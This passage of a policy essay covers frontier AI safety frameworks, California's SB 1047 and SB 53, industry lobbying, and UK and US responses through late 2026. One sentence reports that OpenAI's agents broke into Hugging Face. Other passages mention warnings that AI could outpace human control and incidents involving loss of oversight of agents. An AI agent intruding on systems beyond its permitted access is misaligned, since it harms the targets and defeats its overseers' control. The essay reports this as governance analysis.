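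Amodei also listed expensive choices Anthropic had made, including strict filtering of biological requests and the delayed release of an earlier model, Mythos, when Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, questioned its record in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in the newsletter thezvi, agrees that these choices were expensive but suggests that other considerations forced several of them. Nobody outside the company can tell with any confidence which ones were forced.

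The delays are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up speed for safety without a law. They are weaker evidence that thresholds work, because incidents explain most of the delays better than any published rule does. A framework that relies on incidents loses its main advantage over waiting for harm. Each pause also lasted only as long as the company wanted. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

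### When a framework becomes legally binding

SB 53 makes large developers in California follow the frameworks they publish, so the dispute over wording in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex has legal consequences. OpenAI may have broken the law if Mowshowitz and Adler are right, but not if its own interpretation is correct. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. A court could do so later, but it would have to interpret a text the defendant wrote, and vague wording would make a violation harder to prove.

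Anthropic avoided some of this risk by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, shortly before the law took effect, and leaving its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Calvin complained that it contained nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Anthropic says it keeps the two separate so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on the gravest risks rather than grow to cover every legal duty.

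Both descriptions may be accurate. A developer that could be penalized for breaking its own promises has a good reason to put the modest ones in the legal document and the ambitious ones elsewhere. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.005 percent of the roughly $20 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly close to earning when Gallagher wrote. Anthropic still wrote a second framework, which suggests that it takes legal liability more seriously than the size of the fine would imply.

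An auditor would not solve this problem, because a company with a weak framework would probably pass the audit. Gallagher prefers the arrangement in American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies have to comply. Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength while the technology is changing so fast. In 2026 Anthropic needed several attempts to define a single threshold for automated research, which gives his view some support. Those attempts also show that the developer gains when it redrafts the threshold itself.

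## What developers did when binding AI laws were proposed

SB 53, which makes large developers in California follow their own frameworks, was the state's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. Governor Newsom had vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and companies and trade groups sent letters about them to Sacramento. The letters show who thought there was too little evidence, who objected on other grounds, and whose requests ended up in the law.

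### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol.

The protocols resembled the companies' voluntary frameworks, but the developer's precautions had to satisfy a legal duty to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Stelling and colleagues later found that readers of the voluntary frameworks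 usually could not tell whether a company had followed them.

If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it for much beyond training and testing. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have gone to court before any harm occurred. From 2027, a state agency would have decided how much computing power brought a model under the law.

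That computing limit determined only which models the law covered. The developer would still have been the first to judge whether a model was dangerous, as it is under a voluntary framework, but under SB 1047 a judge could have decided that the developer was wrong.

### Objections about evidence

Some opponents doubted the danger itself. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She said there was, by contrast, ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, and asked California to set the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the trade group Chamber of Progress accused legislators of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies".

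Developers mostly argued instead that nobody yet knew how to test for the danger. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the bill's safety testing and that it would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In a letter published by SIIA (2024), a coalition of trade groups wrote that it would make "far more sense" to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, finish its work first.

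They had a point, since even Karnofsky expected many of the tests of 2024 to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But Gallagher recounts that in May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the major American AI companies had promised to identify thresholds that would trigger safeguards. A company needs a way to test for a danger to know when it has reached its threshold. Meta could reply that a test may be good enough to guide its own engineers but still too unreliable to be the basis for a lawsuit. That is reasonable, though it limits how much reassurance the public can take from the voluntary promise.

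The trade groups wrote that legislators could consider safety protocols tied to NIST's standards once NIST had finished its work, but they did not say how long it should have. Lofgren did not name a date either, or a finding that would have changed her mind. DuPont's representative in Nevada, by contrast, had given legislators a date for the ozone studies.

### Objections about cost, liability and federal authority

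Most of the trade groups' letter raised other objections to the bill as it stood in May 2024. Under that version, a first violation could have cost a developer 10 percent of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, and later violations 30 percent. A court could also have ordered the developer to delete the model. The groups thought liability should fall on whoever misused a model, and warned that developers would stop publishing their weights if they were liable for other people's misuse. They also expected the bill to cost the state tens of millions of dollars.

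*Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported that Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, told legislators the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's position in technology.

On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that biological and nuclear threats were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow the industry and drive engineers out of California. It did not argue that evidence was lacking, and it quoted Lofgren on the risk that companies would leave the state, not on the science. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety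 bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the protocols but not to what the protocols would contain.

The same letter, which asked legislators not to pass a binding bill, contains the closest parallel in the Californian debate to DuPont's use of its promise in Nevada. To show that the federal government was already dealing with the problem, OpenAI listed the voluntary commitments that it and other AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. It also praised the voluntary commitments it associated with President Biden's executive order on AI as "a valuable framework".

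The pledges were one item on a list that included the executive order itself and several bills in Congress, so it's hard to say they mattered much. Lofgren asked for the same outcome in her letter without mentioning them. OpenAI also said it supported three federal bills, which it described as backing the government's AI Safety Institute, widening access to computing for research and paying for AI education. None of those aims required a developer to do anything before releasing a model.

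### How Anthropic amended the bill

Anthropic tried to change SB 1047 rather than stop it. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes the company proposed.

Anthropic based much of its argument on its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had applied the policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable, so it argued that a law could fairly require every large developer to have something similar. But the first launch had also exposed many ambiguities in the policy, even though the company's leaders had spent months drafting it. Anthropic concluded that the state should require developers to publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, but let them decide what it contains.

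Under this plan, courts would examine the quality of a developer's protocol mainly after a catastrophe. If the protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic called this deterrence and preferred it to "pre-harm enforcement", arguing that developers knew better than officials which precautions worked. But a company might not survive to pay for a catastrophe, and even if it did, the victims could not be compensated in full. If-then commitments were supposed to bring in safeguards before anyone was hurt. Anthropic's plan kept that feature but let each company choose its own safeguards.

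The company also wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and to give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under its changes, courts could still have ordered a developer to lock away a model's weights, but no longer to destroy them. Whistleblower protection would have covered employees but not contractors.

Wiener accepted many of these changes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported his view that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, and Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes him as believing that they met the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The amendments removed the regulator, moved some of its powers to another agency, and took away part of the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. They kept the annual audit,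 the short reporting deadline and the protection for contractors.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and feared that Congress would not act in time. Anthropic expressed much more urgency than OpenAI did in its letter of the same day, but it still did not endorse the bill when an endorsement would have counted most.

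### The veto

In a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the Assembly, members of Congress acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems with its basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The legislature passed it anyway at the end of the month.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with enforceable consequences. But he said any Californian approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. He also objected to using size to decide which models to regulate. He argued that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

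Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It covers models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a law for the largest models gives false security, SB 53 does so at least as much as SB 1047 would have. Newsom may have changed his mind after reading the report by the experts he had convened, which gave him reasons to require disclosure. It seems more likely that he had objected mainly to the duties in SB 1047, because the duties changed far more between the two bills than the threshold did.

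Newsom's veto message offers little support for the charge that frameworks displace laws, because it never mentions the companies' voluntary policies. He deferred to federal experts and wrote at length about protecting an industry in which California had 32 of the 50 leading companies. Wiener did connect the veto with voluntary commitments. In a statement on the California State Senate site, he called the companies' pledges admirable but unenforceable and complained that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". His statement describes the situation after the veto but doesn't show that the pledges caused the veto.

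### What survived in SB 53

SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic proposed in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 than to SB 1047 itself. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the 15-day deadline that Anthropic had requested.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety document | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Up to the developer | Up to the developer, on ten listed topics |
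| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban, but the state could act on imminent catastrophic risk | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None proposed | None, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| After a catastrophe | Quality of the protocol affects liability | Quality of the protocol affects liability | No equivalent |
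| Reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 omits the part of Anthropic's plan meant to make companies write good frameworks. Anthropic warned Newsom in August 2024 that if a law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face no penalty beyond public disapproval. SB 53 does penalize a developer for misleading the public about its framework. It also fines a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework, but a developer can avoid that fine by promising less.

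SB 53 doesn't say where a developer must set its thresholds. A developer that has promised stricter protections once its model gives a novice a 10 percent chance of building a biological weapon could raise the figure to 50 percent and still comply, as long as it published the new version of its framework with a justification within 30 days. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, which affects which companies the law covers. The law doesn't give the department a similar task for the thresholds.

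An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 to check that developers kept their promises, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Late amendments also kept risk assessments of models that companies use internally from the public, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Developers now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reports that legislators softened the disclosure rules partly at the industry's request.

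Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. It praised the bill's disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It would still have preferred a federal law, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The endorsement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wanted a binding law, because it backed a particular bill with penalties before the final vote. However, the law required little that the company was not already doing.

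GovTech names Meta and OpenAI among the largest and most vocal opponents of SB 53. Gizmodo describes OpenAI's opposition as indirect, because the company criticised California's approach without naming the bill. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group opposed it unless legislators amended it, though some may not have had time to react to the latest changes. By then the public argument was mostly about duplicate and inconsistent rules, and much less about whether AI was dangerous.

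The law's text is the best evidence of how the voluntary frameworks influenced it. The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting must be mandatory. Legislators therefore cited the frameworks as a reason to pass a law, as Christiano and Karnofsky had hoped.

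Gallagher argues that getting anything passed in California, New York or Europe meant working with the industry's existing approach instead of replacing it. The frameworks may therefore have made a law easier to pass while limiting what it required. They did not make SB 53's lighter terms inevitable, since SB 1047 had based much stricter duties on the same kind of document. But once SB 1047 had failed, they gave legislators a fallback that one of the leading developers would support.

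### Europe, New York and Illinois

OpenAI used a European code to argue for lighter rules in California. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and its code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the code. PYMNTS also quotes OpenAI as saying that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

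OpenAI (2025) warned that inconsistent state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked California to align its rules with national and international standards. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that the state accept compliance with other frameworks in place of its own requirements.

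This would have spared companies from writing two reports on the same model. It would also have made it hard for California to demand more than the European code, which lets companies set their own risk tiers. California adopted a much narrower version in SB 53, under which the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal rule is at least equivalent. SB 53 has no such provision for European rules.

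New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when Newsom signed SB 53. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* suggested that the New York bill might have withstood the large companies' lobbying better than SB 53, but late amendments in both states had removed some of the liability, transparency and financial remedy provisions that the sponsors wanted. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026. Registration is one of the measures Casper and colleagues proposed.

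Illinois followed with its own rules for frontier developers, SB 315. Companies that object to a patchwork of state laws can now point to three, but compliance is easier than OpenAI predicted in 2024, at least in California and New York. The basic duty is the same in both states, so a developer can write, publish and follow a single framework.

### Waiting for Washington

Nearly everyone who opposed SB 1047 said that AI safety was a federal matter, and Anthropic agreed in principle. The argument is sound, since a biological weapon could cause harm outside California and companies sell the same models in every state. But asking a state to wait amounts to asking for no law unless a federal law is coming, in which case the state loses only a few months.

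The Trump administration tried and failed to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt those laws. According to Gallagher, the recommendations proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress had followed them, it would have removed California's requirement to follow a framework without replacing it with anything similar.

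Developers who say they support "federal regulation" could mean either this plan or a demanding national law. The blueprints that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published by August 2026 are more informative, because they commit each company to some specifics. A clearer test is whether a company would keep the state laws until Congress had passed something at least as strict. Anthropic came closest to meeting it in 2025, when it preferred a federal law but backed the state one anyway. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI asked California to defer to federal efforts that were mostly guidance, voluntary pledges and bills that Congress had not passed.

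### Money and lobbying

GovTech describes a "massive outpouring" of lobbying money late in the session that produced SB 53. Technology companies also put millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to support industry-friendly candidates. San Francisco Public Press describes a nationwide effort by large AI companies to limit regulation.

The bill's supporters relied more on organisers than on money, as far as the Assembly's analysis shows. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, and trade unions, civil society groups and Anthropic supported it. It became law without the audits they had sought. Lobbying may explain why the audits were dropped, though legislators who remembered Newsom's earlier veto also had a reason to send him a modest bill.

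Election spending is harder to connect with any particular clause. A super PAC can influence a legislator who never receives money from it, because the legislator knows it might fund an opponent, and this pressure wouldn't appear in a letter or an amendment.

### What companies tell federal agencies

Comments to federal agencies are a more open channel, because anyone can reply when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information. The agency has to consider comments on a proposed rule before it issues the final one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI to find out whether companies were swamping regulators with technical evidence that nobody else could match.

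The researchers used a language model to extract every source that the comments cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. After adjusting for comment length, they found that universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

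Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as individual companies. Tran and colleagues suspect that the two divide the work, with companies making informal arguments and their associations making the legal ones. The coalition letter against SB 1047, which examines the bill's definitions and penalties in detail, fits this pattern.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through superior information. They also think that the industry's citing so little evidence "conflicts deeply" with its calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The second conclusion is weaker because their business category includes every kind of company, and they did not compare the comments of companies that had demanded evidence with those of other companies. Citing many sources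 also doesn't make a comment correct.

The finding does narrow the charge, because developers following the tobacco companies' example would be expected to file studies in this setting. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed. When AI businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to work that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. But that amounts to 75 citations in all, in a field where everyone uses unreviewed papers.

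Companies may not need comments because, as Tran and colleagues note, they have far greater advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A request to wait for NIST also needs no citation, since it relies on evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### The calls of September 2026

In September 2026 developers began asking for rules and, in some cases, for a slower pace. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV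 Bharat reported.

The part that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted immediately was voluntary. Later that month, both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

On 9 September, OpenAI also endorsed four bills that the Californian legislature had passed and Newsom had yet to sign or veto, according to Nair (2026). SB 813 requires independent assessments of AI risks, AB 1405 sets standards for the people who audit AI systems, AB 1864 deals with biological threats, and SB 1119 deals with children's safety. OpenAI (2026) had already told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, which concerns companion chatbots and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

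The two auditing bills matter more here because they address the main weakness of SB 53. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a bill that required an annual audit, arguing that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. Two years later it supported compulsory assessments under state law. Its support could still affect the outcome, since Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill at the same stage.

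OpenAI had self-interested reasons to change its position. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Nair thinks this clearly accelerated the shift. A company under investigation gains from appearing to welcome inspectors, and one that already pays for outside testing loses little if its competitors must pay too. These motives would make the endorsement less admirable, but it would still be just as useful to people who want the law. The endorsement is also hard to reconcile with the claim that developers always work to postpone binding rules.

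An audit law would still leave the important choices to the developer if the auditor only checked whether the developer had followed its own framework. An auditor who assesses the risk independently can disagree with the developer's conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's. Even that is weaker than SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

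### Karnofsky's timetable

In 2024, Karnofsky expected voluntary frameworks to come first, then formal standards with audits in perhaps as little as two years, and only then binding rules.

The first step happened roughly as Karnofsky described, with twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Legislators moved sooner than he had suggested. California made the frameworks binding in September 2025, about a year after he wrote, before anyone had agreed on the standards for their contents that he thought would have to come first. The bills on auditors and independent assessments reached Newsom in 2026, close to two years after Karnofsky wrote.

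This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that promises would lead legislators to delay. California's legislature passed bills on independent assessment only a year after SB 53, which also counts against the fear that a weak law would end the campaign for a stronger one. Neither fact shows that a strict law will pass soon.

The timetable for substantive rules has slipped. Karnofsky wanted regulators eventually to require the tests and safeguards that had worked. Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, or between August 2026 and August 2027. That period has begun, and SB 53 still doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are enough. Anthropic was still rewriting its own threshold for automated research in July 2026, so a legislator who wanted a tested standard to copy would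 have struggled to find one.

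## Governments, voluntary pledges and international panels

Britain has probably done more than any other country to study frontier AI, but it still has no law for the companies that develop it. Its ministers have said since 2023 that they need to understand the technology before regulating it. A government might say this whether it was preparing a law or avoiding one, and for the first year or two it would do much the same things either way. The difference appears once the government understands enough to legislate, because one that is avoiding a law will still say it needs to learn more.

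### From Bletchley to Seoul

The idea for the frameworks came partly from government. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to supply that understanding. The institute tests models and advises ministers but is not a regulator.

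According to the Society for Computers & Law, a House of Lords committee warned in early 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies raced to dominate the market. The committee also thought the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should do more to promote the technology's opportunities. It wanted more competition and transparency, so its warning only partially supports critics who want stricter limits on dangerous models.

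At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies would define the thresholds themselves and had to explain how they had chosen them. They would take "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but those governments could not reject a threshold.

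Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. They planned to discuss proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the following summit in Paris. The Paris summit of February 2025 adopted no such thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed its declaration. Many companies had published frameworks by the end of that year, so developers were setting thresholds while governments had none to compare them with.

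In Britain, responsibility for the work was split between departments. The technology department, which then housed AISI, did not set thresholds for dangers that other departments handled, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the department. In September, ministers admitted that parts of it had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

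### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won the election, the King's Speech that July included a vaguer promise to seek appropriate legislation, but no frontier AI bill followed.

The UK government's need to learn more about AI could have been a reason to legislate rather than delay, much as Casper and colleagues recommend. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that any narrow first bill should build regulatory capacity and advance scientific understanding of frontier AI's dangers.

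In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, the UK government defended further study. It argued that without a shared scientific understanding, the country risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). It also said that working closely with companies had made their models more secure. That is a real benefit of voluntary cooperation, but the government named no finding that would lead it to legislate.

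Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a power to shut down a malfunctioning model in an emergency. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). It promised to continue its "long-term, science-led approach". A British power would indeed be insufficient, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, but a shutdown order could still stop a model running in a British data centre.

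Three days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which no single body coordinated regulation. The committee of MPs and peers was concerned mainly with harms such as discrimination and sexualised deepfakes. It wanted whoever was best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it, and complained that developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations using their systems.

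Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to a Commons committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Narayan made his fullest case on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed four inspectors. He argued that laws are useless without people who have the skill to enforce them. But the inspectors would have achieved just as little if mill owners could have turned them away. AISI has the opposite problem from the early reformers, with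 more than a hundred technical experts but no frontier AI law to enforce.

The UK's AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

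A week later, on 19 October, the government did propose a binding measure. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, considers it too weak, though he works for HelmGuard, which monitors AI agents, and may gain from stricter rules. By his account, the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but reporting near misses remains voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have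 to write to her.

Both descriptions could be right, because a power can cover many companies and still apply only in rare circumstances. The clause resembles a legally binding if-then commitment, but according to Miller, the government can use the power only after an incident. Most developers' thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards before an incident happens.

The government has also put money into its approach, which suggests that ministers want more than the appearance of action. On 24 October it announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

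However, AISI can test unreleased models only while others allow it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing some leading models, and that AISI had only recently resumed its tests when Narayan spoke. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force the US government to share the model, and a company might respond by not selling it there.

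A Commons committee proposed something similar in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The MPs had heard that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. They want ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could pause training, stop a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session.

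Twelve days after their report appeared, Burnham told senior MPs about a letter he had just received from AISI. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

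Burnham responded with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan for G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a requirement. Khan (2026) pointed out the next day, in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, that the government had still not committed to new AI laws.

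The letter makes it harder to justify further delay as preparation. Britain created AISI so that ministers would understand the risks before they legislated, and AISI has now told them that nobody can show the safeguards will be good enough. Ministers have not said whether this uncertainty calls for restrictions or more research.

But there is little sign that the industry is holding them back. Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI companies had themselves said "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* by Byrne (2026), one of the MPs who questioned him. Doubts about what one country can achieve and hopes for economic growth explain the lack of a bill at least as well as regulatory capture does.

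### Two White House pledges

American presidents have twice announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. President Biden did so with seven companies in July 2023, and President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the heads of six companies on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part both times. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Western Journal, quotes the 2026 text at length.

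| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external tests before release | Internal monitoring during training and use |
| Role of outsiders | Help to test models and report flaws | An auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work |
| Who receives the findings | The public, through reports on capabilities and limits | An independent committee of the company's board |
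| Capability thresholds | None | None |
| Connection to law | Lasts until regulations cover substantially the same issues | "May make sense to codify" the steps later |
| Special penalties | None | None |

Neither pledge is an if-then commitment, because neither names a capability that would require a company to delay a model. Both are weaker in that respect than the promise companies made in Seoul. The 2026 text is stronger on management, since it brings in auditors and makes directors responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems. But it doesn't require public reports, and the companies choose their own auditors.

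The two texts also differ on legislation. In 2023 the companies promised to keep their commitments until regulations replaced them, so they expected some regulation to follow. The 2026 signatories wrote only that codifying the steps might make sense as the technology evolved. Mark Zuckerberg called the new agreement "a start", but nobody set a date for the next step.

Sanger (2026) writes that the agreement goes beyond Biden's because the companies will embed outside experts in their development work who can raise the alarm. In the published wording, however, the companies promise only "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which a company could satisfy with an annual visit from one. The agreement also names no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

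Officials gave different reasons for relying on pledges. In 2023 they mainly argued that federal rules could not keep up with new models. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI had made an earlier congressional report on it obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The administration also argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

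Trump's point about complexity is hard to reconcile with the agreement he signed. If an outside auditor can assess a model's controls for a board of directors, the same auditor could assess them for a regulator. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, judged the pledge far better than an international agreement that might take years. He was probably right that diplomacy would be slow, but a national law was also an option.

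The Cato Institute makes a more careful defence, arguing that a flexible pledge can adapt as AI changes and that audits may find faults before anyone is hurt. If something did go wrong, the audits would also help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. Because the companies made their promises publicly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, might be able to punish any that broke them.

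But before the FTC could punish a company for breaking a promise, it would have to establish what the company had promised. The agreement calls for "robust" controls without defining the word, and Cato itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls qualified. Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Cato also worries about companies that never signed, and about smaller ones that had no say in rules that may later bind them.

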